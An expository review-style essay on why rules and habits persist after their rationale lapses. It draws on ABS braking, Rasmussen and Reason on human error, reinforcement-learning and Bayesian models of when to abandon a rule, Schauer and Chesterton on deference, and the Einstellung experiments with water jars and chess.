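# Rules and heuristics that persist after their rationale fails, in human operators and AI agents

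## What it means for a rule to outlast its reason

People who run reactors, fly aircraft or treat patients mostly follow rules that have worked before, and so do the software agents that have begun to do some of the same kinds of work. This is usually a strength, since nobody has time to work out every decision from scratch. But a rule can stay in use after the reason for it has lapsed, and the results range from a wasted minute to a destroyed plant. Psychologists, accident investigators and AI researchers have all studied such cases, though seldom in the same terms.

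Pumping a car's brakes is an everyday example. Before anti-lock brakes became common, driving instructors often taught people to press and release the pedal repeatedly so that the wheels would not lock (Carr, Barnes and Crimeni, 2014, *Lay Driver Technique for Crash Avoidance Brake Application*). A car sliding on locked wheels does not respond to steering. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) senses when a wheel is about to lock and pumps the brakes itself, up to 15 times a second according to *Anti-Lock Brake Systems*, the State of Oregon's advice sheet for drivers. The driver now only has to press hard and hold. Someone who still pumps the pedal eases the brakes each time the foot comes up, and Jeep warns in an owner's manual that this lengthens the stopping distance.

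A *rule* is a stored link from a recognised situation to an action, such as pumping the brakes when a car starts to skid. It may be stored in a written procedure, a person's memory or a machine's training. The *cue* is the reading, sign or wording that triggers the rule, here the feel of the skid. The *rationale* is the fact that makes the rule a good idea, here that steady hard pressure on ordinary brakes locks the wheels. *Persistence* is continued use of a rule after its rationale has failed in the case at hand.

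A driver in a car with ABS meets the same cue as before and still remembers the rule to pump the brakes. Only the rationale no longer applies, and the driver can follow the rule without thinking about why it exists. Many drivers could not have checked whether the rationale still held anyway. Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2*, a report for the American road-safety regulator, cite a 1996 survey in which 57 percent of drivers thought their vehicle had ABS, when only about 17 percent of light vehicles on American roads did. Drivers who wrongly thought they had ABS risked the opposite mistake of stamping on ordinary brakes.

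### How a rationale fails

Sometimes a rule loses its reason because the equipment or the world changes. A baker turns her loaves round halfway through baking because the back of her oven runs hot. When the bakery buys an oven that heats evenly, she keeps turning them, although opening the door now only lets heat out.

Sometimes a rule fails even though conditions have not changed, because someone applies it to a case its makers did not have in mind. A lost walker follows the nearest stream downhill because every stream leads to a village in the valleys where she grew up. But she is now on a plateau edged with cliffs, where the stream leads to a waterfall.

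Sometimes the cue is missing or false. Suppose a shop's ordering program buys milk whenever the stock file shows fewer than twenty bottles. If the file freezes at fourteen, the program buys milk every morning while the cold room fills up. The frozen file is a *masked indication*, a reading that does not show the true state because it is absent, stuck or false.

The last example differs from the others because buying milk when milk runs low is still sensible. A rule's rationale assumes that the cue tracks some state of the world and that the action helps in that state. The action has stopped helping the baker and the walker, while the ordering program's cue has stopped tracking how much milk is left. The baker could discover her mistake by thinking about ovens, but thinking about the ordering rule would not reveal that the file had stopped updating. That requires a second source of information,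 such as a look in the cold room.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

The standard account of how skilled people use rules comes from Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic research laboratory and had designed a reactor control room (Surfing Complexity, *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, 2026). His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguished three levels of performance.

Skill-based performance is smooth movement without conscious control, such as riding a bicycle. The person usually cannot explain how they do it. In rule-based performance, the person follows a stored rule to combine such routines in a familiar situation. The rule may come from experience, someone else's instructions or earlier problem-solving, and the person can normally state it. Knowledge-based performance begins when a person has no rule for an unfamiliar situation. They then have to state the goal explicitly, use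 a mental model of the system to predict what different plans would do, and choose a plan.

Rules outlast their reasons mainly in rule-based performance, and Rasmussen's description of it shows why. People at this level often do not formulate the goal, because the situation triggers the rule. They keep the rule because it worked before, by a kind of "survival of the fittest" among rules. The goal may come only after a long sequence of acts, so they may get no early sign that they are moving away from it. To correct course midway, someone must also do the knowledge-based work of analysing how the system is responding now, since nothing at the rule-based level checks whether the rule's rationale still holds.

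Rasmussen also distinguished between reading an instrument as a *sign*, which only triggers or modifies a stored action, and reading the same instrument as a *symbol*, which stands for a property of the system and can be used in reasoning. His example is a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. If the needle is out of place when the valve is shut, the operator's stock response is to recalibrate the meter. This treats the reading as a sign of a faulty instrument, which is usually correct. If the needle is still out of place after recalibration, the operator has to start treating the reading as information about flow and consider that the pipe may have a leak. An operator who simply recalibrated again would be following the rule after its reason had failed. Rasmussen thought the shift from signs to symbols was difficult, and illustrated this with testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the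 American reactor that partly melted down in 1979.

### Strong-but-wrong rules

The psychologist James Reason based his classification of errors on Rasmussen's levels. His *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008) distinguishes misapplying a good rule from applying a bad one. A doctor who misses meningitis in a feverish child during a flu epidemic has misapplied a good rule. Most fevers in an epidemic are flu, but the doctor overlooked signs that this one was not. A technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster applied a bad rule, because he habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them.

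Rules that outlast their reasons fall on both sides of this division. The lost walker misapplies a good rule, because hers still works in her home valleys. Pumping the brakes was once a good rule but has become a bad one for every car with ABS. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008), Reason writes that investigators could trace nearly 70 percent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry to bad procedures. But that category includes documents that were wrong, missing or impossible to understand as well as those that were out of date, so the figure doesn't measure how often a once-sound rule had expired.

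Reason calls a familiar, usually successful rule a *strong-but-wrong rule* when someone applies it where it does not fit. *Types of Errors*, a patient safety teaching page from the Josie King Foundation, describes the behaviour as in keeping with past practice but not with current circumstances.

Reason explains errors of this form by how people find a rule. He calls people "furious pattern matchers" who, faced with a problem, look for a familiar pattern and take the rule that comes with it. The match depends on similarity to past cases and also on frequency. When the evidence leaves the choice open, people do what they have done most often in that sort of context. The more often a rule has worked, the more readily it comes to mind, even when it does not apply. The errors should therefore be predictable, and a wrong action should tend to look like the right action for a more common case.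 Reason considers defaulting to the usual response "very sensible when one is forced to guess", rather than a defect of the mind.

An outline of Reason's 1990 taxonomy in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* lists conditions under which people misapply good rules. One is the first exception to a rule, because a person has no experience of the rule's limits until it has failed once. Another is the presence of countersigns, indications that the rule does not apply, which are easy to miss among the indications that it does. Overload makes them easier to miss, and so does a rule's long record of success. With ABS, the obvious countersign is the pulsing of the pedal when the system takes over. In the 1996 survey, 34 percent of drivers thought a vibrating pedal meant something was wrong with the brakes, and another 30 percent did not know what it meant. Laboratory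 psychologists study a related tendency, the *Einstellung effect*, in which people keep using a practised solution when a better one, or the only working one, is available.

### What persistence is not

A *slip* is an action that departs from what the person meant to do. In the summer of 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus," he told the inquest. Reason classifies this as a slip, in which a well-practised sequence takes over while the person's attention is elsewhere. To an observer, it would have looked the same as a mistake by a driver who had thought about the bridge and trusted his usual route. Only the driver's testimony distinguishes the two, and accident investigators do not always have that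 evidence.

A *deliberate violation* is the opposite case, in which a person knowingly breaks a rule. Reason describes a British Rail rule that forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. Some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, so shunters stood there anyway, and the danger that justified the rule still killed some of them each year.

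Not understanding a rule's purpose can lead to either error. In *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis*, many of the rule-based mistakes connected with hospital systems involved misunderstanding a procedure's purpose. *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, a paper on surgery, warns that staff can cause serious harm when they break rules whose basis they do not understand, as when a surgeon keeps operating with a hole in a glove.

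Other rules were never sound. The technician's way of handling old wires had presumably caused no trouble on many earlier jobs, but that did not give it a rationale. He had learned something false rather than held on to something that had once been true.

### Machines that follow rules

A *policy* is a machine's learned mapping from observations to actions. Training favours whatever actions did well in the training situations, so a policy can contain a rule but no record of why the rule worked that its designers can easily inspect.

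A *language-model agent* is a language model (a program that has learned to produce text) that acts in steps by calling software tools such as a search engine or a database. Its rules may come from its training, its written instructions or notes it saved during earlier tasks. A *silent change* is a change in a tool or environment that produces no error message or warning, and it leaves all of these rules in force.

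James Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes depends on intention. An investigator can at least ask a person what they intended, but intention is much harder to establish for an AI agent's policy. Investigators therefore have to rely more on the behavioural definition of persistence when they study machines.

### What would count as evidence

A study of persistence has to show that the rule once worked, that its rationale then failed, and that the actor kept using it. Real cases often provide evidence for only some of these points. When the oil platform Piper Alpha exploded in 1988, the emergency procedure required everyone to gather in the galley, high in the accommodation block. According to Reason, that put them in the path of a fireball that came more than an hour later, and most of those who complied died. Some divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the bottom of the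 platform and survived. The rationale clearly failed and people clearly kept following the rule, but it is less clear whether gathering in the galley had ever been a good plan for a large gas fire.

It can also be hard to tell which rule people were following. Reason cites a survey of a large petrochemical plant in which 56 percent of operators and 51 percent of managers used informal procedures, which workers recorded in "black books" and passed on to newcomers. An investigator who compares their actions only with the official manual may be judging them against a rule they weren't following.

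The anti-lock example easily meets two of the conditions, because the old rule worked and ABS removed its rationale. The evidence that drivers still follow the old rule comes largely from what they say in surveys. Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder summarise a 1994 survey of about 1,000 owners of cars with ABS, in which roughly half of those in North Carolina and a third of those in Wisconsin said they would pump the pedal in an emergency. In a Canadian survey of 1,392 drivers of such cars, published in 1998, 18 percent thought pumping was correct.

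In track tests, drivers did not appear to follow the old rule of pumping the brakes. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003) put drivers on a test track and sent a foam replica of a car into their path at an intersection. They had tried to recruit people whose own cars lacked four-wheel ABS, who should have been the most likely to follow the old rule. On video, they saw no driver try to pump the pedal with ABS. Carr and colleagues later reanalysed the pedal forces from 245 of the regulator's test runs and found no pattern of hard presses separated by full releases.

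On wet pavement, 94 percent of drivers in cars with ordinary brakes locked the wheels, even though pumping was still the right thing to do in those cars. Most likely, drivers did not use the pumping rule in a sudden emergency in either kind of car, so they had not given it up when they got into a car with ABS.

Instruction had at most a slight effect on how drivers braked. On dry pavement, drivers who had watched a video about ABS kept the pedal down for 2.46 seconds on average, against 1.93 seconds for those who had not. On wet pavement, where almost everyone triggered the system, the averages were nearly identical. Braking lasted only about two seconds, which left little time to pump the pedal, and Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other kinds of emergency. The track tests did not include a slow descent of an icy hill, where a driver has much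 longer to fall back on the old lesson of pumping the brakes.

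## Theory: why responses persist and when persisting is reasonable

A driver who pumps the brake pedal in a car with ABS will usually still stop, but a little later than necessary. The driver gets no sign that steady pressure would have worked better, so has little reason to change. Learning theory helps explain why old responses survive in such conditions. Probability theory gives a standard for how much contrary evidence should justify dropping them, and it allows more persistence than one might expect.

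### Stored values and planning

Psychologists long disagreed about what a rat learns when it learns to press a lever for food. Edward Thorndike held that it learns a link from a situation to a response (Drummond and Niv, 2024), while Edward Tolman held that it learns that the action leads to a particular outcome. If Tolman was right, the rat should press less once it is full or the lever stops delivering food, whereas on Thorndike's account it should keep pressing for a while, because what it has learned does not include the food.

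Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain does both. They worked in reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. The agent needs an estimate of the value of each action *a* in each situation *s*, which they write as Q(s, a). When reward comes only at the end of a sequence, they define this value by working backwards:

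Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here T is the probability that the action leads to the next situation s′, the sum runs over all possible next situations, and "max" means taking the best action available there. The value of a final situation is the probability of a reward in it.

A planner calculates the value of each action every time it has to choose, using a model of what leads to what. A stored-value learner instead looks up a number it has built up from experience. This is quicker, but the number doesn't record which reward the action brings or why. Kool (2018) notes that planning always takes more time and resources than looking up a stored value.

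Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets. An experimenter then makes the pellets repellent by pairing them with illness, away from the lever. A rat that planned ahead would predict that pressing produces a pellet it no longer wants, and would leave the lever alone. But in Daw and colleagues' model, the value of pressing that the rat stored during training is "insensitive even to known changes in outcome value" until the rat presses the lever and gets the bad food. A rat relying on that stored value could therefore refuse the pellets and still press the lever. Experimenters use this procedure, called outcome devaluation, to identify a *habit*, which is a response driven by its past success rather than by a present estimate of its consequences.

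### Nine unrewarded trials

The simplest way to keep a stored value up to date is to move it part of the way towards each new result:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and the bracketed term is the error in the prediction. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the learner corrects at each step.

If an action with a stored value of 10 suddenly stops producing reward, a learner may keep choosing it for several trials. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the best alternative is worth 4. Each unrewarded trial reduces the stored value by a tenth, to 9, 8.1, then 7.3. After eight trials it is 4.3, still above the alternative. It drops to 3.9 (10 × 0.9⁹) after the ninth, and the learner switches. A planner who is told about the change switches immediately.

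The planner's advantage depends on having information about the change. Without it, the planner will also keep recommending the old action until experience corrects its model. However, Daw and colleagues find that planning uses experience more efficiently, because one new observation can change the estimates for every earlier step in the sequence, whereas stored values are updated one step back at a time.

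A higher learning rate would shorten the nine trials, but slow learning partly protects the learner from abandoning a good action after bad luck. At α = 0.5 the value falls from 10 to 5 and then 2.5, and the learner switches after two trials. But suppose the action normally yields 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, so that its average is still 10. By chance, a quarter of all pairs of trials will yield nothing on both, and a learner starting from 10 would then abandon a good action and might never try it again to discover the mistake.

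The formula also shows how a masked indication prevents learning. If the true reward has gone but a faulty instrument still reads 10, the bracket is zero and the stored value does not change, however many times the learner repeats the action. A software agent that receives no error signal from a failed tool is in much the same position.

The formula does not explain why long practice makes a response more persistent. James Reason thought that people fall back on a rule more readily the more often it has worked, and rats that have pressed a lever for a long time become less sensitive to devaluation of the reward. Under the formula, however, a learner that starts from zero and receives 10 on every trial reaches a stored value of 9.95 after 50 trials and almost exactly 10 after 500, and it switches after nine failures in either case.

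Daw and colleagues attribute the effect of practice to a change in which method controls behaviour. In their model, planning and looking up a stored value each produce an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and the more certain estimate controls behaviour. Early in training, planning is more certain because it makes better use of scarce data. But planning introduces some error at every step it searches, which looking up a stored value avoids. After enough practice, the stored value of pressing the lever becomes the more certain estimate, and the rat no longer adjusts its pressing when the value of the food changes.

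Going to the tray is only one step from the reward, so in the simulations planning still controls it even after long training. Planning also keeps control when the animal has two actions that earn different foods, because its experience is divided between them. On this account, persistence should be worst for simple, much-practised actions at the start of a long sequence. Rasmussen expected trouble with the same actions, but because people get no early sign that they are drifting away from a distant goal.

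The simulations reproduced the pattern in the rat experiments, but this supports the model less than it might seem to. Daw and colleagues tried to match only the qualitative pattern, not the numbers. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* tests a different model on a similar schedule, in which the food's value drops from 1 to −1 after poisoning. According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, researchers have treated reproducing the devaluation effect as a key test of at least three such models. A result that several models can produce does not help much in choosing between them.

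It is also unclear whether strong stored values make people's habits rigid. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, participants who relied more on planning during training were later more sensitive to devaluation. The strength of their stored-value learning had no detectable relationship with that sensitivity. Perhaps people form habits mainly when they don't plan, however strong their stored values are.

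Daw and colleagues see the stored-value and planning systems as "pursuing identical rational ends", not as an irrational part of the brain interfering with a rational one. They consider it sensible to rely on stored values where these are likely to be more accurate, and predict that unexpected changes in a task should favour planning, because changes make old data less relevant. Someone who has run the same plant for twenty years without a change has good reason to expect few changes and to rely on stored responses. When a change does come, that person will be using the method that adapts more slowly.

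### How many failures should it take?

A sensible person would not give up a good rule after one failure, though nine may sound like too many to wait for. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the failures should lower confidence in such a rule.

A school caretaker, for example, presses the reset button whenever the boiler goes out. The rationale is that brief dips in gas pressure put it out, so a reset is enough. While that is true, resetting fails 5 percent of the time. If a valve has worn out, the rationale no longer holds and resetting fails 80 percent of the time. The caretaker initially puts the chance that the valve has worn out at 0.1 percent.

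A failure is 16 times as likely with a worn valve as with a sound one (0.80 / 0.05), so each failure multiplies the odds of a lapse by 16.

| Failures in a row | Odds that the rationale has lapsed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 16 to 999 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 256 to 999 | 20% |
| 3 | 4,096 to 999 | 80% |

After one failure, the caretaker should press the button again, because bad luck is by far the likelier explanation. After two failures, there is a real possibility that the rule has lapsed, and after three it probably has. A successful reset multiplies the odds of a lapse by about 0.21 (0.20 / 0.95), so two failures followed by a success leave its probability at about 5 percent.

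This makes it possible to separate reasonable persistence from persistence caused by slow learning. Suppose a successful reset is worth 10 and a failed one 0, and the caretaker could instead put out electric heaters, which are worth 4. Resetting is worth 9.5 on average with a sound valve and 2 with a worn one. Someone who applies Bayes' rule values resetting at about 8 after two failures and 3.5 after three, so they switch to the heaters after the third. A stored-value learner that starts from 9.5 with a learning rate of 0.1 switches only after nine failures in a row. The six extra failures are due to the way it learns, because three were enough evidence to switch. With a sound valve, three attempts in a row would all fail only once in 8,000 times, but the update formula doesn't take this into account. It lowers the value by a tenth after each failure, whether that failure is the first in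 years or the third that morning.

A lapse can be detected this quickly only if the rule then fails often. If a worn valve raised the failure rate only from 5 to 10 percent, each failure would double the odds of a lapse, and the successes in between would lower them again. It would take roughly 330 resets on average before a lapse looked more likely than not, compared with about four in the original example. Many outdated rules are probably like this. They still work most of the time, or work slightly worse than an alternative nobody has tried, so even an ideal reasoner would be slow to notice that they are outdated.

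The caretaker can't learn from failures they can't see. If the boiler is in a locked building and its status light has broken, successful and failed resets look identical. Neither changes the odds, so the caretaker's estimated probability of a lapse stays at 0.1 percent after three failures or three hundred. Persisting in this case doesn't mean the caretaker has failed to learn from evidence, since none was available.

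A light stuck on green is worse if the caretaker trusts it. Each false green light multiplies the caretaker's odds that the valve is worn by 0.21, and after three of them the caretaker puts the chance at about one in 100,000. Each step of the reasoning is correct, yet the caretaker becomes more confident in the rule while the boiler is cold. To avoid this, the caretaker would have to allow for a broken light in the calculation from the start.

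The passage of time can still be a reason for doubt. In the table, the valve is either worn or sound throughout. If it instead has a 0.1 percent chance of wearing out before each reset, the probability that it has worn out rises to nearly 10 percent after 100 resets and 63 percent after 1,000, even with no readings. A caretaker who understands this has a reason to inspect the boiler at intervals, even if nothing seems wrong.

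### When a check is worth its cost

The caretaker does not have to choose between trusting the rule and dropping it, because an engineer can come and look at the valve. A check is worth making when

p × L > c

where *p* is the probability that the rationale has lapsed, *L* is the loss from carrying on if it has, and *c* is the cost of the check. If an engineer costs £50 and running with a worn valve would ruin a £1,000 boiler, the check pays once *p* exceeds 5 percent. The caretaker should not call after one failure, when the expected loss is £16, but should call after two, when it is about £200. With no readings at all and a 0.1 percent chance of wear before each reset, *p* passes 5 percent after 52 resets.

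If a worn valve could cause an explosion costing £100,000, the expected loss is £100 even if the boiler has never failed, so the engineer should come before every reset. High stakes can justify checking a rule that has never gone wrong.

The condition assumes that the check reliably finds a lapse in time to prevent the loss. A check that catches only half of all lapses is worth half as much, and one that relies on the same stuck light is worth nothing, however careful the caretaker is.

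Checking a rule too often could also do harm if the person drops the rule at every alarm, because some alarms are false. Suppose the engineer is right 95 percent of the time, whether the valve is sound or worn. If the caretaker asks for an inspection when the probability of a worn valve is still at its starting value of 0.1 percent, about 98 percent of the reports of a worn valve will be wrong, because sound valves are so much more common. After two failed resets, the same report would be right about 83 percent of the time.

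Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe a family of theories based on an old idea, that a person stops searching for information when the expected cost exceeds the benefit. They object to these theories' assumption that more information would always be better if it were free. Their own research suggests that more information can make decisions worse, which is one of the main arguments for simple rules.

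### Following a rule without knowing its reason

The caretaker knew why resetting was supposed to work, but many people follow rules without having been told the reasons for them, and people disagree about whether they should. Safety specialists similarly disagree about whether operators should follow procedures or adapt them.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made a detailed case for deference in his book *Playing by the Rules*, which he summarises in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991). He describes a rule as a generalisation that serves some background justification but fits it imperfectly. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is *over-inclusive* because it shuts out a well-behaved guide dog, and *under-inclusive* because it does not cover bears or pigs. In a review of the book, Judith Wagner DeCew stresses that Schauer does not consider such rules defective. They only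 raise the question of what to do when a rule fits a case badly.

One answer is to treat the rule as a rule of thumb and follow its justification whenever the two conflict, so the waiter lets the guide dog in. Another is to treat the generalisation as *entrenched*, meaning that it gives people a reason to act even in cases where it serves its purpose badly. Schauer thinks that only an entrenched generalisation really works as a rule. On his view, then, anyone who has rules will sometimes follow one where its rationale fails.

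Schauer defends this by counting mistakes. People who always follow a rule will get some cases wrong. But people who are free to depart from it whenever they think best will also make mistakes, because they misjudge which cases are exceptions. If following the rule leads to six mistakes in a thousand and using judgement leads to ten, the rule is better, even though each of the six looks like an obvious case for an exception. He argues that abolishing the rule because of one bad result would be like seeing a double six on the first throw of the dice and concluding that twelve comes up more often than seven.

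The Bayesian calculation partly supports him, because one failure is weak evidence against a rule with a good record. It also supports his habit of judging rules from the system designer's position. If a sound rule fails 5 percent of the time, a manager of 1,000 caretakers should expect two or three of them to see it fail on any two consecutive resets. If all the caretakers were free to drop the rule after two failures in a row, some would keep dropping a sound one. The manager may do better to require them to call an engineer instead.

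Schauer's count of mistakes gives weaker support for following a rule when circumstances can change. In his invented figures, the rule produces six mistakes in a thousand cases and judgement produces ten. Suppose that the rule would produce 800 if its rationale lapsed, while judgement would still produce ten. The rule then loses its advantage once the chance of a lapse passes about half a percent. The threshold is this low because judgement was already nearly as good as the rule. An organisation that counted mistakes when it adopted a rule, but has not counted since, cannot know whether the chance of a lapse has passed the threshold.

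Schauer does leave room for exceptions. He suggests that judges in American courts treat legal rules as presumptions, which hold unless there is a strong reason against them. A critic might reply that a judge would have to examine the whole case to find out whether there is such a reason, so the rule would save no effort. Schauer's tentative answer is that a judge can take a quick "peek" behind the rule and investigate only if something stands out. Under the checking condition, a peek can be worthwhile even when a lapse is unlikely, because it takes very little effort. But it works only if the trouble is visible at a glance, so a peek at a status light stuck on green would not reveal a problem.

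G. K. Chesterton's fence is a better-known argument for caution. In a passage from his 1929 book *The Thing*, reproduced in Stafforini's *Chesterton's fence*, a reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to "go away and think" and come back when he can say what the fence is for. He may then be allowed to destroy it.

Chesterton asks for an investigation before the fence is removed, though people often cite the fence as an argument for leaving things alone. Not knowing the reason for a rule is poor evidence that there isn't one, especially if the rule has a long history and the person asking is new. The checking condition also favors investigating first when a mistake would be serious and finding out is easy. Chesterton does not say what to do if nobody can discover the reason, or how long the fence should stand in the meantime.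 Those questions matter in an old plant whose designers have died or a program whose developers have left.

Gigerenzer and Brighton defend simple rules on different grounds, arguing that a heuristic, a rule that deliberately ignores some information, can be more accurate than a method that uses all of it. One of their examples is *take-the-best*, a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks clues from the most reliable to the least and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two. Across 20 data sets, take-the-best looked up 2.4 clues on average and predicted better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that used 7.7. Regression fitted the known data more closely, but partly by fitting accidents that did not recur in new cases.

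The user of such a rule need not know why it works. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe ants that measure the area of a possible nest by running around in it, leaving a scent trail, and counting how often they cross the trail on a second visit. The ants presumably don't understand the geometry. The rule works because the number of crossings depends on the area, and it would keep working as long as that remained true.

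Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, use the term *ecological rationality* for the idea that a heuristic is accurate because it exploits the structure of information in a particular environment, so it can't be called good or bad in general. Collins, in *The power of heuristics*, quotes the caution that "only some simple heuristics will perform well in any given environment". For example, an outfielder can catch a ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant, but the simplest form of this heuristic works only if the ball is already high in the air.

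This is a defence of rules in the environments that suit them. It does not support keeping a rule after the environment has changed, and the 20 tests do not cover that case. In each test, the researchers fitted a method to one half of a data set and tested it on the other half, so the new cases came from the same environment as the old ones. Simple rules might also hold up better than complicated ones when the environment changes, but these tests cannot show whether they do.

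One can object to all three defences that a person who keeps a rule without knowing its reason cannot tell where it stops applying. The waiter who knows only "no dogs" cannot work out whether to admit the guide dog or the pig. The lost walker who followed a stream downhill had no reason to hesitate on the plateau. If she had known that the streams of her home valleys lead to villages because people built beside the water, she could have asked whether anyone lived on the plateau.

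The planning calculation supports this objection. People can change their behaviour as soon as they hear that an oven heats evenly, or that food is now poisonous, only if they know how the action was supposed to help. Otherwise they have to learn from failures, which takes nine trials in the example and may be impossible if one of the trials is fatal.

Knowing the reason for a rule also improves the Bayesian calculation, because a person who knows it can recognize when to raise the starting probability. A caretaker who knows that resetting works only with a sound valve, and hears that half the schools in the county received valves from a faulty batch, should put the chance of a lapse at 50 percent before pressing the button. A single failure would then raise it to 94 percent. Someone who knew only the rule would have no reason to connect the news with the button, and would still put the chance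 at 1.6 percent after the same failure.

Knowing the reason for a rule matters even more when its failures are invisible, because experience cannot correct the rule. A caretaker who knows the reason knows what to inspect. But knowing the reason is not enough, as the shop's frozen stock file showed.

A defender of deference can answer that people are often wrong about the reasons for rules. Someone who has the wrong reason will misjudge the rule's limits, and may do so more confidently than someone who simply obeys. The person who wrote the rule can also include its limits, so that others can apply them without understanding them. For example, a caretaker can follow "Reset twice, then call the engineer" without knowing the Bayesian calculation behind it. The rule will hold as long as the failure rates and costs used in that calculation stay the same, and someone has to be responsible for noticing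 when they change.

Neither calculation can show who that should be, because both deal with a single person who chooses the action and judges the result. Schauer is largely concerned with the division of power. The American Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil suits over more than twenty dollars, a sum fixed in 1791. Hardly anyone would choose that figure now, but Schauer argues that Congress still may not ignore it, because applying a rule and revising it are different powers. Similarly, he argues that a police officer may not use an unauthorised wiretap, even if the officer is convinced, perhaps correctly, that it would do more good than harm.

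Schauer admits that this leaves a conflict, which he calls the *asymmetry of authority*. An officer who is sure that the rule gives the wrong answer may be right to break it, but the people who wrote the rule may be equally right to try to stop her, since they expect many officers who feel sure to be mistaken. They could punish every violation, but Schauer doubts that most societies would be willing to punish someone whose decision turned out well. His alternative is to impose no penalty if breaking the rule turns out to have been the better choice, and an extremely large one if it does not.

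## Laboratory experiments on people

In a laboratory, an experimenter can teach people a rule that works, change the task so that the rule's rationale no longer holds, and count how many keep using it. But participants have usually learned the rule only minutes earlier, and most are students with nothing at stake.

### The water jars

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to imagine three empty jars and work out how to measure a given amount of water. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give the example of jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. If the jars are A, B and C, in that order, the formula is B − A − 2C.

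Luchins's trained group first solved five problems with this formula. They then attempted two "critical" problems, which a shorter formula also solved, and an "extinction" problem, which only the shorter formula solved. The table shows one problem of each type.

| Type | Jars A, B, C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Critical | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
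| Extinction | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

*Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80 percent of a group trained to use a long formula missed the shorter method on the critical problems. People who have not practised the formula generally use the shorter method. On the extinction problem, 64 percent of the trained group failed, compared with 5 percent of a group without that training.

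The rule's rationale fails only on the extinction problem. On a critical problem, the long formula still gives the right answer with some extra pouring, and someone who has just used it successfully five times has little reason to look for another. On the extinction problem, it gives 42 instead of 25, an error anyone can see by doing the sum. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) point out in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* that many participants said the problem had no solution. They had apparently noticed that their rule didn't work but couldn't find another. The baker who keeps turning her loaves in an even oven, by contrast, hasn't noticed anything wrong.

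The gap between 64 and 5 percent probably exaggerates the harm done by practice. The untrained group started with the critical problems, so most had presumably just used the short method when they reached the extinction problem. People who had seen no jar problems would be a fairer comparison group.

The effect is also fairly easy to weaken. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn (2011) had some participants work with real jars at a sink, which weakened the effect, as their title, *Einstellung defused*, indicates. Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*, reported that mindfulness practice reduced rigidity on a computerised version of the task. Luchins stated that the number of practice problems after the first made no difference. If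 so, the jar task is weak evidence about rules that people have followed for years, because the effect it measures seems to be complete after a single success.

### What chess players miss

Experiments with chess players can test rules that people have known for much longer. Young players learn the *smothered mate*, in which White sacrifices the queen to draw a black piece onto the square the black king needs to escape. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet set up a position in which White could force a smothered mate in five moves or a less familiar mate in three. They asked strong players to think aloud while looking for the shortest win, with no time limit. In a second position, they moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the shorter mate still did.

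All six Grand Masters found the shorter mate on the first board. Most of the other players missed it, but they all found it once the smothered mate was no longer possible.

| Players | Found the shorter mate with the familiar one available | Average time to find it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 International Masters | 50% | 23 seconds |
| 11 Masters | 18% | 44 seconds |
| 11 Candidate Masters | 0% | 120 seconds |

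To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the second board to weaker players. Strong players whose board included the familiar mate did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker whose board did not. That is roughly the gap between a Candidate Master and an average club player. The groups were small, with only eight people at each of the weaker levels.

Everyone saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds. Grand Masters needed only seven seconds to succeed, so Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the best players did not just try for longer. But part of the effect may be that people stop looking once they have a good answer, rather than that the answer keeps them from seeing a better one. A Candidate Master who needs two minutes to find the shorter mate on the second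 board, where the smothered mate is not possible, is unlikely to find it in eight seconds on the first.

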